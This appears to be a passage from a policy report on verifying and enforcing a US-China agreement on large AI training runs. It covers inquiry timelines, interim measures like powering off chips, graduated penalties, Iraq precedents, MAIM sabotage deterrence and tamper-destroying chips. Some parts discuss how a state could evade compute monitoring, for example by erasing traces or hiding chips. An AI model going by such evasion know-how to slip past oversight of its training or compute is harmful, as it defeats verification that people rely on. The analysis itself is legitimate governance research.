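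China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account. It said Xi had told Trump they should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The day after the meeting, Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he gave no details of what these would be or when negotiations would take place.

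None of this lets either state verify what the other does. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the understanding. Monitoring would be very difficult, because a weapon looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved its target. The incident channel would carry only what each government knew and chose to report.

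The channel could still help a future verifier clear up false alarms quickly, provided that officials on the other end answer. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), the American scholar Carla Freeman recalls that Chinese officials refused to take US calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days or longer.

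#### Chinese views

Chinese officials support human control of AI but suspect that Washington will use safety to hold China back. In July, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and opposed "placing one country's security over that of others". The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains just before the Shenzhen meeting, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed, exclusive groups.

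These suspicions would affect the choice of checks. An agreement that tracked only American chips would look to Beijing like export controls under another name. Checks that applied equally to both countries' chips and data centres would be easier to defend, though the United States would have to give up more of its secrecy.

China already treats AI partly as an arms-control issue. Its foreign ministry assigns AI to the department that handles nuclear weapons, while the United States divides the subject among several agencies. Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, told a UN meeting in June that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should stay under human control.

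Some Chinese experts have gone further. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a ban on autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because governments could otherwise use the term for different levels of automation. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

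Chinese researchers also co-wrote the paper by Shih and colleagues, which discusses verification through oversight, mathematical proofs and infrastructure, and ways for both countries to develop tools that they trust. The paper does not commit the Chinese government to anything, but it shows that some Chinese experts are willing to discuss verification in public.

The two governments have already discussed sharing methods for testing models, and a modest next step would be joint trials of power meters and network taps. Engineers from both countries could try to defeat the equipment on a few servers running public models at a neutral site, so neither side would have to open a working data centre or reveal an unreleased model. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

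## What must follow a detected violation

Detection does little to deter a state that expects no serious response. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in his January 1961 article "After Detection—What?" Roberts (2001) recalls in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé wanted governments to study how an opponent might escape punishment as carefully as they studied how it might escape detection.

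A year earlier, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé had divided the possible consequences into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. The injured government might also value other policies more than punishing an evasion that had already succeeded.

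Restoring the old situation is also a weak deterrent. If that is the worst that can happen, L in the deterrence condition is zero, and a violator risks nothing by cheating, even if detection is certain. Iklé summed this up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He concluded that the injured state had to be visibly ready to go further, by spending more on defence and accepting a fiercer arms race.

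He was a little too pessimistic about restoration, because a violator that valued the agreement would not want to lose it. That loss is the only penalty in Gan's model of a pause, and it can be enough to deter violations. But the reference agreement gives each state only advance warning of the other's large training runs. Losing that warning would hurt much less than losing a pause, so the agreement needs other penalties.

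### From a flag to a finding

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, sets out a procedure that would also suit the reference agreement. Under the draft, a two-country Executive Council makes the main decisions and a technical body does the monitoring. The last column of the table combines the draft with the methods described earlier for checking declared work.

| Step | Who decides | Time allowed | How an accused state could clear itself |
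|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | The technical body, or either state's own analysts | None set | Explain the reading, for example by correcting a clerical error |
| Inquiry | Any member that has a concern | 36 hours to acknowledge it, five days to clarify | Supply records of the flagged jobs for a rerun |
| Challenge inspection | The Executive Council, by consensus | Access within 24 hours of the decision | Open the site to inspectors whom both sides have approved |
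| Finding | The Executive Council | None set | Contest the evidence in a closed technical session |
| Penalty | The Executive Council, or a state acting alone | None set | Stop the activity and let others confirm that it has stopped |

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification. Scher and colleagues halved this to five days because AI develops so fast, and they think even that may be too long.

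The weakest point is the consensus rule. As long as the Council has only two members, nobody can inspect an American or Chinese site unless the accused government agrees. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. With that rule, the accused state could not block an inspection alone.

The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and raising the limit requires another consensus. A verifier with hundreds of sites to monitor would have to settle most flags by examining records and save inspections for those it could not explain.

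Twenty-four hours' notice is a reasonable compromise for counting chips, because a large cluster is hard to move in a day, and officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it while they wait. But the notice is too long for preserving data, since an operator could erase most traces of a training run in that time. Network taps would help, because an operator that had erased the data behind the recorded hashes would fail the check.

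An innocent state needs a way to clear itself without giving away its secrets. Under the draft, inspectors are to pass on only what matters to the agreement, but the technical body must also give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. A laboratory that fully answered an accusation might therefore hand its records to a rival government, which would reinforce the loop of suspicion that Daley describes. Instead, a panel like the one he proposes for testing equipment could examine the records and release only its conclusion.

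The procedure also has to distinguish a violation by a government from one by a company acting without the government's knowledge. A government that did not know could stop the training run, surrender the partly trained model and prosecute the company's managers. Some governments would use a company as cover, so a second case blamed on a rogue laboratory should count against the government.

### A 30-day run and a 45-day inquiry

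Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a state secretly starts a 30-day run just above it on 100,000 declared H100s. A power meter flags the site on day 2, and the two governments begin an inquiry that takes 45 days.

The inquiry ends on day 47, when the model has existed for 17 days. Detection was nearly immediate and the finding was correct, but neither stopped the run. Daley says a system this slow "provides information, not a warning". The model's weights could also have been copied before the inquiry ended. If they fill one terabyte, a 100-gigabit-per-second link can copy them in 80 seconds.

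A faster procedure could leave time to act. Under the MIRI draft, the accused state would have to explain itself by day 7. If the Council took three days to approve an inspection, inspectors could enter on day 11 and, if they needed five days, finish on day 16. The other state would then have two weeks to respond before the model was complete. That margin would disappear if the Council argued for two weeks, or if the accused state had more chips. A million H100s would finish the same run in three days, before the explanation was due.

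For a pause, Gan likewise counts the time needed to respond to cheating as well as the time needed to detect it. A secret programme can catch up faster the longer the pause has lasted, so Gan suggests response deadlines that tighten over the years, or an earlier scheduled end to the pause.

#### Acting before the verdict

The parties could also agree on interim measures that take effect after a credible flag and imply no guilt. Under the MIRI draft, for example, the operator must power off the chips if the technical body cannot get enough assurance from its current methods, and inspectors or approved devices confirm that they stay off. The draft also lets the technical body limit the bandwidth between chips, since training usually needs much faster connections than inference.

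The next table applies three measures to the example at the end of day 3, when the run is 10 per cent complete.

| Interim measure | Where a guilty run stands on day 47 | What an innocent operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Finished, and probably copied | Nothing |
| Closer monitoring | Finished, but with better evidence of what it was | Some secrecy |
| Slow connections between chips | Probably far from finished | Most training, but less of its inference |
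| Chips powered off | Still 10 per cent complete | 44 days of work |

Powering off the chips is the most reliable of these responses, because even a simple power meter can show that a building full of chips is off. Slowing the chips' connections would disrupt an innocent operator less, but methods for training over long distances would make it less effective.

Interim measures greatly affect k, the share of the gain that a violator keeps after detection. In the simplest deterrence example, deterring a violator that kept 90 per cent of its gain would require a detection probability above 91 per cent. If the verifier stopped the run after three days and erased the unfinished model, the required probability would fall back to about 50 per cent.

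The cost of interim measures falls on innocent operators. Idling 100,000 H100s would waste about $2.1 million a day, or $93 million over 44 days, assuming the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip and a working life of four years. The earlier example of 499 compliant sites had roughly 260 false alarms a year. Stopping a site for 44 days after each false alarm would idle about 6 per cent of the sites' total capacity, while stopping it for five days would idle less than 1 per cent. A quick inquiry therefore helps honest operators as much as the verifier, because it makes interim measures affordable. An agreement could also require the accusing state to compensate operators it had stopped without good reason, which would discourage false accusations.

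None of this helps much at a hidden site, where the verifier has no meter and must first get inside. A state could also refuse to power off a declared site, but the verifier would see the refusal within minutes and could treat it as a violation.

### Choosing a penalty

NIPP's questions about past violations cover government responses ranging from inaction and renegotiation to sanctions and military action. The ratings below are rough judgements for an agreement between the United States and China.

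| Response | How soon it takes effect | Would a government carry it out? | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Days | Probably, because it costs little | Low |
| Loss of chip supply or market access | Months, because existing chips keep working | Quite likely, though its own companies would lose sales | Moderate |
| Suspending its own obligations | At once | Yes, unless it fears a race more than a cheat | Moderate |
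| Wider sanctions | Months or years | Doubtful without allies | Moderate to high |
| Sabotage or military force | Hours or days, once prepared | Doubtful against a nuclear power | Very high |

Daley recommends graduated consequences, such as closer inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access. Under the MIRI draft, the Council could demand extra monitoring, make a violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

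A graduated scale of penalties makes threats easier to believe. Suppose a government threatens a penalty of 50, but its rival sees only a 10 per cent chance that the government will impose it. The rival's expected penalty is 5, less than a penalty of 8 that it considers certain. A graduated scale also gives a violator a reason to stop after the first penalty. If every offence brought the maximum penalty, a state caught hiding 1,000 chips would face no further penalty for using them.

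Penalties have to rise quickly for repeated offences, or a rich state could accept the lower ones and keep violating the agreement. Extra inspections would not deter a government that expected a decisive lead in AI within a month.

A state can suspend its obligations without anyone's help, but it may not want the freedom it gets back. Roberts points out that the United States was never going to answer Russian violations of the ban on biological weapons by rebuilding the arsenal it gave up in 1969. Under the reference agreement, the injured state could stop declaring its own training runs. This would deprive the violator of warning without requiring either side to train anything dangerous.

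#### Getting other governments to help

Sanctions work better when allies join them, and to join, allies have to believe the evidence and care about the violation. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts thinks the episode damaged trust in later American accusations, but adds that governments may find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to impose penalties.

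Even governments that accepted the evidence might not care enough to respond. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states little interest in Iraq's. Many governments might see an undeclared training run in China as a quarrel between superpowers. The UN Security Council, the last resort under several arms-control treaties, could not act against either superpower, because both have a veto.

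Iklé also expected sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones. The government most willing to risk a secret run may therefore be the least deterred by the prospect of sanctions.

Making threats public in advance could help a little. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear strategy for deterring foreign theft and sabotage of American AI a significant gap. It recommends a short public statement to influence rivals and a detailed, largely secret plan to guide officials. The same approach would suit treaty violations, since officials who have already chosen a response can act during a 30-day run.

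#### Iraq from 1991 to 1998

Governments took years to act decisively against Iraq, even though it was a known violator. After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council created a special commission to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The Council's members were united at first, but Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors, and the political will to keep up the pressure weakened. In December 1998, after seven years of disputes, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The inspectors had left just before the attack and did not return until November 2002.

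In 2001, Roberts wrote that nearly a decade of effort had failed to bring two violators, Iraq and North Korea, back into compliance. Roberts blamed a lack of capability or will among the governments that were supposed to enforce the rules. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The delay hurt both sides. Coe and Vaynman found that the bombed state had already suspended its programmes but could not convincingly prove it. An AI agreement would need a quicker penalty for obstruction and a clear list of what an accused state must show to end the penalties.

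Iraq was also much weaker than the countries enforcing the rules. Roberts thought that joint action had become more feasible since the Cold War because the worst violators were no longer great powers. An agreement between the United States and China would recreate the situation that worried Iklé, in which the violator can retaliate.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

The MIRI draft still permits force through "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A state may use them as a last resort against a project aimed at superintelligence, if it has credible evidence and the action is proportionate. It must state publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards.

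A nuclear power would find that promise hard to keep if its data centres had been attacked. The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Force would also be disproportionate to most violations of the reference agreement, which allows training runs of any size if a state declares them.

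In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a threat that could work without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would covertly sabotage the project and, if that failed, escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually wider hostilities. Knowing this, no state would expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

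Unlike most treaty penalties, which rely on punishment, MAIM relies mainly on denial. In the deterrence condition, MAIM would reduce the violator's gain, so it does not need a large L.

#### The observability problem

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states cannot see each other's progress well enough for this. Chips and data centres are poor guides to capability when a new algorithm can matter more. Development is spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to report it. Spying could also look like theft or preparation for an attack.

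A government that missed a real superintelligence project might lose everything, but one that mistook a national cloud-computing scheme for such a project might attack it and start a conflict. Arnold fears that each side would feel pressure to strike first, because it would expect the other to strike on equally doubtful evidence.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, adds that the proposal is partly circular. Its supporters expect threats of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, but a state must be able to detect violations before it can credibly threaten to respond to them. Sabotage may also only delay a project, because developers can resume from a saved copy of the model. Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11 per cent of a cluster and the rest kept working, a 30-day run would take less than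 four days longer.

Hendrycks and Khoja, both at the Center for AI Safety, replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that states would spy on each other and consider sabotage anyway, so it is safer to discuss red lines and agree on an order of escalation. They also say that fully automated AI research, their main example of a red line, would take months or years to produce superintelligence in most projections, which would leave time to respond.

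They answer the objection that the red line is vague by arguing that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. They also address the objection that sabotage only delays a project, arguing that a rival determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions.

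The first reply is fair, but it doesn't make the observations more reliable. Even if the race is to blame, a government with an ambiguous satellite image still has to decide whether to attack without knowing what the building contains. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable versions of MAIM include verification and enforcement. Abecassis wants red lines earlier in the process, around chip manufacturing or large concentrations of computing power, which are much easier to monitor than the automation of research.

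A chip agreement could supply some of the missing evidence, though an attack requires much stronger evidence than an inquiry does. In the earlier example, a site flagged by two different checks had an 87 per cent chance of being in violation. That would easily justify powering it off for five days, but if governments bombed every such site, about one in eight of the sites they hit would not have broken the agreement.

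### When punishment would come too late

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the self-checking chips described above, argues that punishment after the event may not be enough if an AI catastrophe could make enforcement pointless. A state that had gained control over its rivals would not pay a fine, and a disaster might leave nobody to enforce one. The memo therefore calls for chips that make it technically impossible for any state to break the rules alone.

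The chips would have to become permanently useless if anyone tampered with them. One suggested method is a small charge of nanothermite, a material that burns extremely hot, which would ignite if someone opened the enclosure or the backup power ran out. This would act faster than any council, but it would also destroy the chips before anyone could appeal, so an innocent owner could lose them to a faulty sensor or a dead battery.

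The memo is right that no later penalty can deter a violator who expects to be beyond punishment, but its solution is years away. The memo aimed for prototypes by the end of 2025, and secure chips would then have to replace the millions already in use. An agreement made before that replacement has to rely on people noticing a violation and responding.

Early warning partly answers the memo's argument, because stopping a violation during training is a form of prevention. A run stopped on day 3 produces no finished model, so the verifier does not have to rely on the threat of later consequences. This works only if the run lasts long enough for the verifier to respond and the verifier can reach the chips, so the memo's objection still applies to a three-day run or one at an undiscovered site.

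Graduated penalties can start even earlier if the agreement also bans preparations for a violation, as the MIRI draft does with unmonitored clusters. To train in secret, a state might first have to leave chips off its declaration, disconnect a meter or turn inspectors away. None of these acts is catastrophic, and the other state could punish each of them early enough for the punishment to make a difference.
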